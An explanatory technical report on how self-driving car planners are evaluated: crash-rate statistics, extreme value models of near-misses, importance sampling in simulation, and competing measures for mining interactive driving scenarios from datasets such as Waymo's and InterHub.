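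Less serious outcomes can be tested over far fewer miles. In the 2013 figures, American drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would be enough to test a driverless car against those rates. Waymo's driverless cars had passed 200 million miles by August 2026. That is more than enough to compare injury rates, but too few miles to establish the death rate, even if there had been no deaths.

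Simulated miles are cheaper, but the same arithmetic applies. To estimate a probability *p* with a relative error *ε*, O'Kelly and colleagues give the number of random trials as roughly

trials needed ≈ 1 ÷ (*p* × *ε*²)

Estimating a probability of one in a million with a standard error of 10% of its value takes 1 ÷ (0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million trials. That many trials should produce about 100 of the rare events, and a random count that averages 100 typically varies by about 10. Only about two experiments in three would come within 10% of the true value. For 95% of them to do so, each would need about 384 million trials.

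### Extrapolating from the worst moments

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any on record. Hydrologists use it to estimate how often a river will rise above its highest known level. Road safety researchers use it to estimate how often crashes will happen from data on near-misses, without having to wait for crash data to accumulate.

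The researchers first divide the recorded traffic into blocks, such as one per encounter, and keep only the lowest TTC in each. They then negate these values, because the standard formulas describe unusually large numbers and a dangerous TTC is a small one. An encounter with a minimum TTC of 2 seconds becomes −2, a closer one with a minimum of 0.8 seconds becomes −0.8, and a collision is at zero.

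Next they fit a curve to these values. Theory shows that the largest values from many large blocks of independent measurements tend toward one family of curves, the generalised extreme value distribution. It gives the probability that the worst moment of an encounter is no worse than *x* as

*G*(*x*) = exp{−[1 + *ξ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*)}

Here *μ* sets where the worst moments typically lie, *σ* sets how widely they spread, and *ξ* sets how quickly the dangerous end of the curve thins out. The part of the curve beyond zero represents crashes, so the crash probability of an encounter is 1 − *G*(0). The expected number of crashes in a period is the sum of these probabilities over all its encounters.

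The result depends heavily on *ξ*, which is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Suppose that *μ* is −1.8 seconds and *σ* is 0.5 seconds:

| Shape (*ξ*) | Encounters with TTC below 0.8 seconds | Encounters ending in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 10% | 1 in 87 |
| −0.20 | 7% | 1 in 580 |
| −0.25 | 6% | 1 in 10,000 |
| −0.30 | 5% | None |

The four curves look much alike where data is plentiful, and it would take many encounters to tell them apart. Yet their crash probabilities range from zero to more than 1%. When the shape *ξ* is negative, the curve has a hard limit. At *ξ* = −0.30 that limit is a TTC of 0.13 seconds, so the curve assigns zero probability to any closer encounter, including a crash.

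### A test on a Miami street

Anis and colleagues applied this method to the two-dimensional TTC values they calculated from Argoverse 2. They chose Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, a busy street with many recorded scenarios, and divided it into 10 junctions and 18 one-way stretches between them. At every moment of an 11-second scenario, they projected the vehicles' motion three seconds ahead and recorded when, if ever, two vehicles would touch or one would reach a kerb or central reservation.

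The analysis uses one time-to-collision (TTC) value per encounter. Each scenario has 110 moments, a tenth of a second apart, and TTC barely changes from one to the next. Counting every moment separately would give long encounters more weight than short ones and break the theory's assumption that the measurements are independent. Earlier studies using fixed cameras often took the worst value from several minutes of traffic, but an 11-second scenario is too short for that.

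In the model, *μ* and *σ* varied with conditions such as relative speed, distance and lane width. The effects of some conditions could also differ from site to site, and estimates for sites with few encounters drew partly on data from the other sites. For encounters between vehicles, relative speed and distance mattered most.

Anis and colleagues fitted the model to 70% of the encounters and used the remaining 30% to test how well it ranked encounters that passed a severity threshold above those that did not. For encounters between vehicles, the AUC (the chance of ranking a random pair correctly) was 0.89 on stretches between junctions and 0.82 at junctions. For kerbs and central reservations it was 0.79 and 0.75.

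These scores are less impressive than they look, because the model's inputs include the relative speed and distance at the moment when time to collision was lowest. Those two values provide most of the information needed to calculate severity. A harder test would use only information from a second or two earlier.

The scores also don't show whether the crash probabilities are right. The model predicted too many encounters at the most severe thresholds and too few at the milder ones, which is worrying because the method is meant to extrapolate beyond the most severe encounters. Anis and colleagues could not compare the results with real crashes because the street's crash records did not give precise enough locations.

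The published estimates give reason not to read the crash probabilities literally. Judging by the size of the coefficients, the inputs appear to have been measured in standard deviations from their averages. On that assumption, the modelled TTC for a vehicle encounter at a junction with average conditions cannot fall below about 1.1 seconds, so the crash probability is zero. If the relative speed is one standard deviation higher and the distance one standard deviation lower, the probability is about one in four. Averaging over the uncertainty in the estimates would make both figures less extreme, but neither resembles a crash rate on a real street. Anis and colleagues describe their result as a measure of relative risk, not a prediction of crash numbers.

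The choice of data also limits the result. The scenarios in Argoverse 2 were chosen for being unusual and interactive, so even a well-calibrated probability would apply to those scenarios and not to average traffic.

### Simulating danger more often

Simulation offers a way to count crashes themselves without running 100 million trials. In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than they are on the road, then give each result less weight to compensate. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, set out the correction as

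weight = probability of the conditions on the road ÷ probability of the conditions in the simulation

Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is abrupt, that one abrupt cut-in in ten ends in a crash, and that the others never do. The crash probability is then 1 in 100,000, and 1,000 ordinary simulations would probably contain no crash. If an engineer makes half the simulated cut-ins abrupt, 1,000 simulations will contain about 500 abrupt cut-ins and about 50 crashes. Abrupt cut-ins are now 5,000 times as common as they were, so the engineer counts each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. The total is 0.01 crashes in 1,000 simulations, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the original probability.

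The method can go wrong when a crash comes from a type of cut-in that the engineer didn't expect to cause one. In this example, a crash from a gentle cut-in would have a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a crash from an abrupt cut-in, so it would far outweigh the other 50 combined. The estimate would still be correct on average over many repetitions, but any single experiment could be far off. If the engineer left out gentle cut-ins entirely, the estimate would miss the crashes they cause.

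The ideal simulation would contain only conditions that lead to a crash, in their true proportions. Building it would require knowing the crash probability in advance, so engineers approximate it by trial and error. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method. They ran a batch of simulations, picked the most dangerous ones, for example the worst 1%, and shifted the starting conditions and driver behaviour toward those. They then repeated the process with a new batch.

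They simulated a 2 km stretch of motorway in California with an ego vehicle and five other cars. They trained the other cars' driving policies to imitate recorded motorway traffic, and the search could alter those policies as well as each car's starting position, angle and speed. They measured danger by the minimum TTC and estimated the probability that it would fall below a chosen threshold. The search ended up boxing in the ego vehicle and making the cars behind it about 20% faster.

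The most dangerous conditions came up 2 to 20 times as often as in ordinary random simulation. For a planner that relied mainly on lidar and a threshold of 0.14 seconds, the estimates were:

| Method | Simulations | Dangerous events per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Random | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

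With equal numbers of simulations, importance sampling cut the standard error by more than a third. But the table excludes the search, which ran 100 batches of 5,000 simulations. Random sampling with the same total of 600,000 simulations would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half that of importance sampling, so for events this rare the search used more simulations than it saved.

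The results were better for a second planner, which drove mainly from camera images. Its search needed only 20,000 simulations, and the gain in accuracy saved more than that. The gain also depends on how rare the dangerous events are. With the lidar planner and a threshold of 0.20 seconds, where dangerous events were about a hundred times as common, importance sampling was no more accurate than random simulation.

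The near-miss measure affected which dangers the search found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision (TTC) from the centre of the ego vehicle, which is closer to its sides than to its bumpers. A car scraping along the side can therefore reach a lower TTC than one that runs into the back, and the search produced frequent sideswipes. An engineer who used this search to collect dangerous scenarios would get too many sideswipes because of how TTC was measured.

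Sarkar and Czarnecki reported a far larger gain, about 10,000 times over random simulation, for cut-ins based on recorded driving in Michigan. Their problem was much smaller, because the search chose only the speed of the car cutting in and the gap it left, whereas O'Kelly's team had about 500 quantities to adjust. Sarkar and Czarnecki also sorted drivers into eight types by how much they cared about distance, TTC and making progress. The search selected a type as well as a set of numbers, so an engineer could see what sort of driving caused the danger. The search was a third faster than the cross-entropy method on the same cut-ins.

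Both experiments involved short encounters. Longer drives are harder because every choice by every simulated driver has its own weight, and a drive's weight is the product of them all. If each weight averages 1 and typically varies by 20%, the product typically varies by about 47% of its average after five choices and by about seven times its average after 100. A few drives then largely determine the result.

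Shuo Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan addressed this with dense reinforcement learning, published in *Nature* in 2023. They used it to train the surrounding vehicles to create danger for the vehicle under test. According to Mcity, the university's test centre for automated vehicles, the team removed the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected and trained only on the moments that call for action. The surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time, so only a few choices in each drive need reweighting.

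Feng's team tested a real automated vehicle on motorway and urban test tracks, with simulated cars added to the physical road. The method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. This speedup is not directly comparable with the 2 to 20 times that O'Kelly's team found, because the tests involved different events and the possible speedup grows as the event gets rarer.

None of these methods can be more accurate than the simulated traffic. Importance sampling corrects for the changes it makes to the traffic, but not for errors in the original traffic model. If real drivers cut in abruptly twice as often as the model assumes, the crash estimate in the earlier example will be half what it should be, however many simulations an engineer runs.

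### Comparisons with real crashes

Some of the most direct evidence about near-misses comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which researchers fit cameras and sensors to people's cars and record months of ordinary driving. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the first large one, the 100-Car study, around Washington, DC, in the early 2000s. In about two million miles, it recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes, or about eleven near-crashes for every crash. The researchers defined a near-crash as an encounter that needed a rapid evasive manoeuvre.

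Virginia Tech researchers compared crashes with near-crashes in 2010 and found that drivers who had more of one also tended to have more of the other. They saw no sign that the causes differed. Adding near-crashes to the data made estimates of risk factors more precise but also tended to make the factors look less dangerous than they were. This bias makes sense for a factor like inattention, because a driver who is looking away is less likely to brake in time, so a larger share of that driver's close encounters end in crashes instead of near-crashes.

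Few of the 69 crashes in the sample were serious, and many were too minor for anyone to call the police. The study is therefore good evidence that near-crashes are associated with minor crashes, but weak evidence about fatal ones. Some of the association across drivers may also reflect how much and where each of them drove.

SHRP 2, a later American study, recorded more than 3,000 drivers at six sites. It was large enough for researchers to study crashes without using near-crashes as substitutes. In 2016 they estimated the effects of distraction, impairment and other factors from 905 crashes that had caused injury or property damage.

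Traffic engineers have instead asked whether places with more conflicts have more crashes. In the 1980s, American researchers counted conflicts at 46 junctions around Kansas City and found that, for some types of crash, conflict counts predicted crash rates nearly as well as past crash records did. The Federal Highway Administration got a weaker result in 2008, when it compared conflicts from its simulation software with crash records at 83 junctions with traffic lights. Conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, while models based on traffic volume accounted for 68%.

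The second comparison partly tests the traffic simulator, which produced too few conflicts between left-turning and oncoming vehicles. It still sets a useful standard, which is that near-misses should predict crashes better than a simple traffic count does. Busy junctions have more near-misses and more crashes, so a correlation between the two means little unless near-misses meet that standard. Reviews of the research have found mixed results and no standard rate for converting conflicts into crashes. Studies define a conflict in different ways, and the ratio of conflicts to crashes changes with the type of encounter.

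### When the causes differ

A near-miss is a dangerous encounter that didn't end in a crash because somebody acted in time or had good luck. The number of crashes depends on how many dangerous encounters there are and how often the response to them fails. Suppose one junction has 1,000 near-misses a year and one in 10,000 of its dangerous encounters ends in a crash, while another has 500 near-misses a year and a crash rate of one in 1,000. The second junction has five times as many crashes as the first, even though it has half as many near-misses.

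Near-misses probably differ most from the worst crashes. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. Drivers who are drunk or asleep may never brake. Their crashes differ in kind from an attentive driver's near-misses, so there is no reason to expect a curve fitted to those near-misses to predict them. Extreme value theory can extend a pattern beyond the data only if the same process also produces the more extreme events.

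Davis, Hourdos and Xiong reply by separating the situation from the driver's response to it. Two encounters can begin identically and end differently because one driver reacted sooner. If researchers know how a dangerous situation begins and how drivers' responses vary, they can calculate how often it will end in a crash.

For example, if a car is 24 m behind a slower one and closing at 8 m/s, and its driver can brake at 6 m/s², braking uses up 5.3 m of the gap. The remaining 18.7 m gives the driver 2.3 seconds to react. If one driver in 1,000 takes longer than that, one such encounter in 1,000 will end in a crash. The number rises to 20 if 2% of drivers take longer because they are looking at their phones. The near-misses may look the same in both cases. Separating situation from response therefore answers the objection only if researchers can measure the slow and absent responses, which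 are rare.

Self-driving cars fail for different reasons from people, so a conversion rate from human driving may not apply to them. A planner that always brakes late but never fails to brake could produce many low TTC values and few crashes. Another might keep generous gaps yet fail to detect an unusual vehicle and hit it, with nothing alarming in its log beforehand. In the left turn, a planner that routinely turns ahead of oncoming traffic with a post-encroachment time of 1.2 seconds might be less dangerous than one that always waits but occasionally fails to detect the pedestrian.

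Engineers can take a near-miss from a log, run a planner through it thousands of times in a closed-loop test while varying the speeds, the timing and the pedestrian's behaviour, and count how often the planner crashes. The near-miss then only has to provide a realistic starting point, so engineers no longer need a conversion rate from near-misses to crashes. But the starting points have to include the situations in which the planner fails, and a search based only on low TTC will miss some of them.

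## How interaction and its density are measured

Near-miss measures show how close road users came to colliding. Many encounters that are hard for a planner never come close to a collision, because the people involved settle early who will go first. To find these encounters in a driving log, researchers also need a measure of interaction.

### What counts as an interaction

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reviews how road safety researchers, game theorists, sociologists and linguists use the word "interaction" and proposes a common definition. In this definition, road users are interacting when an observer can interpret the actions of two or more of them as responses to the chance that they will soon want the same space at the same time. Some safety researchers had also required a collision course, but the paper drops that condition because road users often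 adjust too early for one to arise.

An interaction requires both road users to adapt. If a pedestrian waits for a car and the driver goes past without slowing or looking, only the pedestrian has adapted, so this isn't an interaction. It could be one if the driver had noticed the pedestrian and then deliberately looked away to signal that the car would not stop. The two cases could leave identical tracks in a driving log.

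Observers can also disagree about the same scene. Suppose a pedestrian walks toward the road while looking at a phone. The driver of an approaching car sees an obvious conflict, the pedestrian is unaware of any, and a bystander who expects the pedestrian to stop sees only a potential one. Markkula and colleagues defend this dependence on the observer because road users have to act on incomplete information.

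This definition of interaction is hard for a program to apply when searching millions of scenarios. The program has to identify which agents are interacting and when the interaction starts and ends. It also has to determine that the agents would have behaved differently without the conflict, but driving logs record only what happened.

Researchers use proxies for interaction that they can calculate from tracks. Some describe interaction intensity, which is how much agents must change their motion to resolve their conflicts. Others describe interaction density, which is how many agents and conflicts a scenario or dataset contains.

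### Counting nearby agents

The simplest measure of density is the number of agents within some distance of the ego vehicle. Jiang and colleagues describe one study that treated vehicles within 20 feet (about 6 m) of a target vehicle as interacting with it, and another that used the density of road users in an area to judge how interesting a scene was. Counting agents requires only their positions at one moment and no assumptions about where they are going.

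The count measures crowding rather than interaction. On a residential street with 20 parked cars within 40 m, the ego vehicle gets a count of 20 even if nothing else is moving. The left turn, with one oncoming car and one pedestrian, gets a count of 2. More than half the agents in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset are stationary, which seriously distorts the count. Leaving out stationary agents would remove the parked cars, but also any driver who has stopped to wait for a gap. Even moving vehicles can be close together without needing to react to each other, for example on either side of a central barrier.

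Traffic volume has a similar weakness. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, used drones and traffic cameras to record vehicles at 11 locations. The one junction with traffic lights had 63 vehicles a minute, compared with an average of 34 at the junctions without lights and 29 at the roundabouts. A search by volume would therefore favour the junction with lights. But traffic lights keep most conflicting streams apart, and Zhan's team describes interactions at such junctions as rare and slight. At the junctions where every driver has to stop, cars reach the line almost together and drivers inch forward to negotiate who goes first.

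### Comparing arrival times

To identify interactions in their recordings, Zhan and colleagues compared when two vehicles would reach the conflict point, where their paths cross or merge. For each vehicle,

time to conflict point = distance to the conflict point ÷ speed

One measure of interaction compares how long two vehicles would each take to reach the point where their paths conflict. The pair counts as interacting if the difference between those times is ever 3 seconds or less. For example, a car 30 m from the conflict point at 10 m/s is 3 seconds away, and one 40 m from it at 8 m/s is 5 seconds away. The difference is 2 seconds, so the pair counts. In merges and lane changes, which can happen anywhere along a stretch of road, the conflict point is where the recorded paths joined.

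The formula does not work for a car waiting at a stop sign, because a stationary car's time to the conflict point is infinite. For vehicles that have to stop, Zhan's team measured how long they waited instead. They treated 3 seconds as a normal stop and counted any longer wait as an interaction. This rule does not identify whom the driver was interacting with, and it would also count a driver who waited that long to read a road sign.

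These rules pick out 13,375 interacting pairs among about 40,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours of video. The dataset's interaction density is the ratio of pairs to vehicles, about one to three. Compared with two earlier datasets, NGSIM and highD, it has more pairs whose arrival times differ by less than a second. It also includes several near-collisions and one slight collision.

The density is high largely because Zhan and colleagues recorded at rush hour in places where drivers have to negotiate, so their ratio is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Recording from above also helped, because a car's own sensors often miss some of the road users that other drivers are responding to. A log from a car may therefore show a driver braking without showing why.

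Two cars can have a small difference in arrival times even when neither has to adapt. Suppose one car is pulling away from a standstill and is 50 m from the conflict point at 5 m/s, while another approaches from 200 m away at 20 m/s. At these speeds, both are 10 seconds away, so the difference is zero and the pair counts as interacting. But if the first car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it will reach the conflict point in about 5.5 seconds, well ahead of the other. The rule keeps the smallest difference over the whole encounter, so one such moment is enough for the pair to be counted.

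The more basic limitation is that the rule handles only two vehicles at a time. Jiang and colleagues object that real interactions often involve several road users whose actions depend on one another. For example, one car may brake for another and force a third to wait. A list of pairs does not show how much harder the whole situation is than its parts.

### The effort needed to resolve a conflict

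Jiang's team built InterHub, a collection of interactions from four public datasets, around a different quantity. They asked how much the vehicles would have to brake or accelerate, in total, for all of them to get through. At each moment of a log, their method works as follows:

1. It projects every vehicle's path 5 seconds ahead, assuming that the vehicle keeps its present speed.
2. It links two vehicles if their projected paths cross and their arrival times at the conflict point differ by less than 3 seconds. The vehicles must come from different lanes, which rules out one car simply following another.
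3. It joins the links into chains. If A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, all three belong to the same potential interaction, even if A and C never conflict.
4. It searches for the set of accelerations and decelerations that separates every conflicting pair by a required time gap with the smallest total, ignoring signs. Limits on speed keep the solution physically possible.

That smallest total, in m/s², is the interaction intensity. An interaction is under way whenever the intensity exceeds a threshold, and it continues through drops below the threshold that last up to 3 seconds.

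Take two cars approaching a crossing at right angles, each 30 m away at 10 m/s. Both would arrive after 3 seconds. Suppose they must pass 1 second apart. If one car keeps its speed, the other has to cover its 30 m in 4 seconds, so its acceleration *a* must satisfy

30 = 10 × 4 + ½ × *a* × 4²

This gives *a* = −1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking. If one car instead arrived a second early, it would have to cover 30 m in 2 seconds, which takes an acceleration of 5 m/s². If one car arrived half a second early and the other half a second late, the total would be 1.6 + 0.8, or about 2.4 m/s². The smallest total is therefore 1.25 m/s², when only one car brakes.

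If a third car is also 30 m from the same point and travelling at 10 m/s, the cars can avoid each other with the least braking by arriving after 3, 4 and 5 seconds. This requires one car to brake at 1.25 m/s² and another at 1.6 m/s², a total of 2.85 m/s². The arrival-time rule would record three pairs, each with a difference of zero, just as it would for three unrelated encounters between two cars. Adding up the braking needed for each pair gives 3.75 m/s², which is too high because it counts some of the braking twice.

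Jiang and colleagues show how intensity changes over time in a case from the Waymo data. Two cars meet at a junction, with a third behind one of them, and at first the adjustment needed is only 0.1 m/s². When a fourth car becomes involved, the intensity rises to about 2 m/s². One car then clears the junction, and the intensity falls as others apparently slow down. The interaction ends 16 time steps after the peak, or 1.6 seconds at Waymo's usual ten steps a second.

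The search produced 65,399 events:

| Source of the events | Events | Mean intensity (m/s²) | Vehicles per event | Mean duration (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 28,666 | 2.02 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| INTERACTION | 19,420 | 2.04 | 2.29 | 0.88 |
| nuPlan | 10,296 | 1.30 | 2.17 | 1.14 |
| Lyft | 7,017 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 1.22 |

Most events are short, mild and between two vehicles. Events with more than two vehicles averaged 3.2 vehicles in the INTERACTION dataset, and the largest had seven. The largest event from Waymo or Lyft had five.

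Jiang and colleagues found that about 3% of scenarios contained an interaction between two vehicles and about 1% contained a larger one, with much the same shares in all four datasets. The similarity is surprising because Zhan's team chose the INTERACTION locations for their conflicts. Part of the explanation may be that the INTERACTION recordings come in 4-second pieces, which are less likely to contain an encounter than longer ones. The shares therefore depend on how each dataset was divided into scenarios and don't measure driving time. They are also far lower than Waymo's rough manual count, which found that the ego vehicle had another road user to respond to in one scenario in four. InterHub's conditions are stricter, so a vehicle can have someone to respond to without meeting them.

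Those conditions leave out several kinds of situation. Jiang's team defined the method for vehicles, so in the left turn it would link the ego vehicle to the oncoming car but ignore the pedestrian. It measures effort only as braking and accelerating, although a cyclist or driver may steer to avoid a conflict. It also excludes following, although Markkula's team lists driving close behind a slower car as interactive behaviour, a way of asking its driver to speed up. The calculation ignores right of way too, so the solution with the least effort may require the car that has right of way to brake.

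InterHub's intensity differs more deeply from the definition that Jiang and colleagues set out to formalise, because it describes what the situation demands of the group rather than what each driver did. In the two-car example, the optimal solution has one car braking while the other carries on unchanged. If the drivers did exactly that, Markkula's team would not usually call it an interaction, because only one of them adapted. One study that Jiang's team reviewed looked at actual behaviour instead, and counted a vehicle as interacting if it braked harder than 2.5 m/s². That threshold would miss a considerate driver who eased off early.

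### Changing one agent's motion

The definition turns on what road users would have done otherwise, and a prediction model can at least estimate that. Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, alter the motion of one agent, forecast how everyone else will respond, and compare the result with the forecast for the original scenario. In symbols,

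*S*(scenario) = *D*(*F*(scenario), *F*(altered scenario))

where *F* is the prediction model and *D* measures how far apart the two forecasts are. If the others would drive much the same either way, the score is near zero. The word "potential" matters, since nobody in the recording has to have been surprised.

This method helps detect conflicts that a constant-speed projection misses, such as those involving a driver waiting to turn left. If the researchers replace the waiting car's recent motion with that of a car already starting to turn, a good prediction model should forecast that the oncoming car will brake. The score is then high even though neither driver did anything unusual.

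Ding's team tried eight treatments of the recorded motion, of which removing the agent altogether is the closest to Markkula's test. They combined these with four prediction models and three ways of comparing forecasts. The version they recommend alters the agent's recent past and uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one forecast into the other, where work depends on how much probability moves and how far.

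To choose among the versions of the score, the researchers needed to know which scenarios people consider interactive. People find it hard to give a scene an absolute score but easier to say which of two scenes is more interactive. Since 1,000 scenarios make 499,500 pairs, the researchers collected judgements on a small number of them and trained a model to predict the rest of the ranking. The recommended score had a rank correlation of more than 0.82 with that model's ranking. This is good but indirect evidence that the score follows human intuition, because any errors in the learned ranking carry over into the comparison.

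By this measure, fewer than 10% of the scenarios in nuScenes were significantly interactive. The score depends on a prediction model trained mostly on routine traffic, so it is probably least reliable in the unusual encounters that researchers most want to find.

### Composite scores

A researcher who does not trust any single quantity can add several together. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, did this to build BehaviorBench, a set of closed-loop tests for planners. They scored scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset with

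*S* = *λ* × sum of [*w* × min(*c* ÷ *τ*, 1)]

Each component *c* is divided by a threshold *τ*, capped at 1 and multiplied by a weight *w*. The multiplier *λ* is 1 if the ego vehicle has to turn or change lanes to reach its goal, and 0.5 otherwise. The table lists the six components and shows the score calculation for one version of the left turn.

| Component | Weight | Threshold | Left turn | Contribution |
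|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents whose recorded paths cross the ego vehicle's | 0.30 | 4 | 2 | 0.150 |
| Changes in the ego vehicle's acceleration | 0.15 | 60 | 30 | 0.075 |
| Changes in the ego vehicle's steering | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Time steps with TTC below 3 seconds | 0.20 | 60 | 15 | 0.050 |
| Agents within 40 m at the start | 0.10 | 10 | 12 | 0.100 |
| Distance to the goal (metres) | 0.10 | 100 | 80 | 0.080 |

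The contributions add up to 0.53. If the ego vehicle did not have to turn or change lanes, the same values would give 0.265. The acceleration and steering terms give more weight to changes made close to another agent, so braking 5 m from a pedestrian counts four times as much as the same braking 20 m away. Distelzweig's team set the thresholds between the 75th and 90th percentiles of each component so that a typical scenario scores well below 1. They excluded scenarios with fewer than three agents or a goal less than 10 m away, then kept the 1,000 highest-scoring scenarios.

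The choice of components affects the ranking. In the worked example, the number of nearby agents and the distance to the goal contribute 0.18 of the 0.53 score, about a third, even though neither requires agents to interact. If 10 of the 12 nearby agents were parked cars and were counted, they would add more to the score than a second and a half of low TTC. The crossing term depends only on whether paths intersect, so a car that went through the junction several seconds earlier counts as much as one that had to brake.

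The multiplier has the largest effect. The oncoming driver is in the same encounter as the ego vehicle but goes straight on, so a scenario centred on that driver's car has its score halved. No such scenario can score above 0.5, however dangerous it is, and all of them would rank below this fairly ordinary left turn. This is reasonable for Distelzweig and colleagues, who wanted scenarios that a planner could not pass just by following its lane and checking for collisions. A turn or lane change helps to ensure that. The formula would need changing before it was used to find dangerous encounters in general.

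In other composite scores, a neural network learns the weights. The Tail Index, which Rao and colleagues proposed in 2025 for long-tail motion forecasting, combines how erratically an agent moves, the risk from its neighbours, and the risk from the scene as a whole. The scene-wide part includes the number of agents per area and the average of 1/TTC over every pair of agents. If one pair has a TTC of 1 second and no other pair is closing, the average is 0.33 in a scene with three agents (three pairs) but 0.015 in a scene with 12 agents (66 pairs). Adding agents that aren't closing on any others therefore raises the density but lowers the average 1/TTC, and the network has to learn how to balance the two.

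### The Interactive Enhanced Driving Dataset

The largest of these collections, released in July 2026, contains 7.31 million interaction segments. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving*. They extracted the segments from the four datasets behind InterHub and a fifth, SIND, recorded by drones at Chinese junctions with traffic lights. They made the collection mainly to train and test models that combine vision, language and driving.

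They search for a much broader range of interactions than Jiang's team does. Their program finds places where two recorded tracks come within 2 m of each other and the vehicles pass no more than 3 seconds apart. It first separates out car-following, then uses the angle between the vehicles' headings to distinguish merging, crossing and head-on encounters. If a vehicle takes part in several interactions at once, the program combines them into one group. As a result, 91% of the segments involve more than two agents.

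Feng and colleagues grade each segment by a composite intensity that combines the vehicle's own response, the change in collision risk and the pressure from nearby vehicles. The weights depend on the type of encounter. In a crossing, they are 0.20 for response, 0.55 for risk and 0.25 for pressure. In a merge, where the space around the vehicle matters more, they are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40.

The risk term has the largest weight in a crossing, but it depends on how much 1/TTC and 1/PET change from one tenth of a second to the next. A fall in TTC from 2.0 to 1.9 seconds adds only about 0.014 to the intensity, while braking at 3 m/s² adds 0.08. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 seconds adds 0.275. Until a collision is near, the intensity therefore mostly reflects the vehicle's own braking and the closeness of its neighbours.

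### Whether the measures agree

Jiang's and Feng's teams searched four of the same datasets, so their counts give a rough idea of how much the choice of measure matters. The last column leaves out car-following, as InterHub does.

| Source dataset | InterHub events | Feng's segments | Feng's segments without car-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 28,666 | 905,026 | 123,772 |
| INTERACTION | 19,420 | 73,055 | 25,111 |
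| nuPlan | 10,296 | 186,958 | 142,752 |
| Lyft | 7,017 | 6,027,456 | 5,313,240 |

Feng's program is not just a looser version of Jiang's, because the ratio between their counts varies widely across datasets. Without car-following, Feng's program found 1.3 times as many interactions as Jiang's in the INTERACTION data, 4 times as many in Waymo's, 14 times as many in nuPlan and about 750 times as many in Lyft. The ranking of the datasets also changes, with Lyft having the fewest interactions by Jiang's method and by far the most by Feng's.

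The definition of interaction may not explain all of this difference. The teams may have processed different amounts of each dataset, and Feng's segments centre on an ego vehicle, so one encounter may appear more than once. Still, more than four-fifths of Feng's collection comes from Lyft, so a model trained on all of it would learn mainly from Lyft traffic, while one trained on InterHub would learn mostly from Waymo and INTERACTION.

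The measures can treat the same scene differently. The two cars that reach an empty crossing together satisfy the arrival-time rule and have an InterHub intensity of 1.25 m/s², but BehaviorBench would exclude them because there are fewer than three agents. A line of cars driving nose to tail produces many of Feng's segments but no InterHub events, because their paths don't cross. Jiang and colleagues accept that this leaves out some dangerous situations, such as a car closing fast on the one in front, which they don't consider interactive.

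The measures are most likely to agree on a busy junction where several vehicles arrive together and have to brake, and least likely to agree when drivers handle the situation well. If the ego vehicle in the left turn slows early and waits for the oncoming car and the pedestrian before turning, the recording contains little braking and no low TTC. InterHub's intensity may stay below its threshold. BehaviorBench's score still includes two crossing paths and the full multiplier for a turn, but loses most of the terms that depend on abrupt movement. Ding's score could remain high, because it depends on what the oncoming driver would have done if the ego vehicle had gone first. This patient version of the turn may be the most valuable one to collect as an example for a planner to imitate.

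## Finding rare scenarios with rules, queries and human review

Researchers looking for examples of a rare situation have to search far more recorded driving than people could watch, so they automate the search, which they call mining. In the simplest form of mining, an engineer writes down the conditions that define a situation, and a program returns every stretch of the driving logs that meets them.

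### From tracks to a query

Ettinger and colleagues used rules and queries to build the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in 2021. A program first checks simple statements against the tracks and the map, such as "agent A changed lanes at time t". Another statement records that two agents crossed paths, with the time gap between them and the difference in their headings. The results are stored in a database, and engineers combine several statements into a query to find more complex situations. Going through the tracks is slow but happens only once, because each new query searches the stored results.

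A query for the left turn, with its oncoming car and its pedestrian, might look like this:

```
FIND   ego vehicle E, car C, pedestrian P
WHERE  E starts a left turn at a junction
  AND  E has no green arrow
  AND  C comes from the opposite direction and goes straight on
  AND  E and C cross paths during the turn, less than 3 seconds apart
  AND  P walks over the crossing at the exit of the turn
  AND  E and P cross paths during the turn, less than 3 seconds apart
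KEEP   10 seconds before and after E and C cross paths
```

In the earlier example, the gaps were 1.2 seconds for the oncoming car and 0.7 seconds for the pedestrian, so the query would find that turn. With a limit of 1 second, the query would miss it because the oncoming car's gap was too long. With a limit of 6 seconds, the query would also return many turns in which nobody had to adjust.

The query would miss some dangerous versions of the turn at almost any limit. The gap is a form of post-encroachment time, so an emergency stop by the oncoming driver can lengthen it to several seconds. If the pedestrian jumps back onto the kerb, her path and the ego vehicle's never cross, so there is no gap to measure. An engineer could add queries for hard braking near junctions and for pedestrians who turn back, but would have to think of those cases first.

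### What Waymo's queries returned

Ettinger's team ran queries for nine kinds of interaction: merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, left turns and right turns at junctions, vehicle encounters with pedestrians and with cyclists, close passes, and hard accelerations. They searched orders of magnitude more driving than they released. The released dataset has 574 hours from 1,750 km of road in six American cities.

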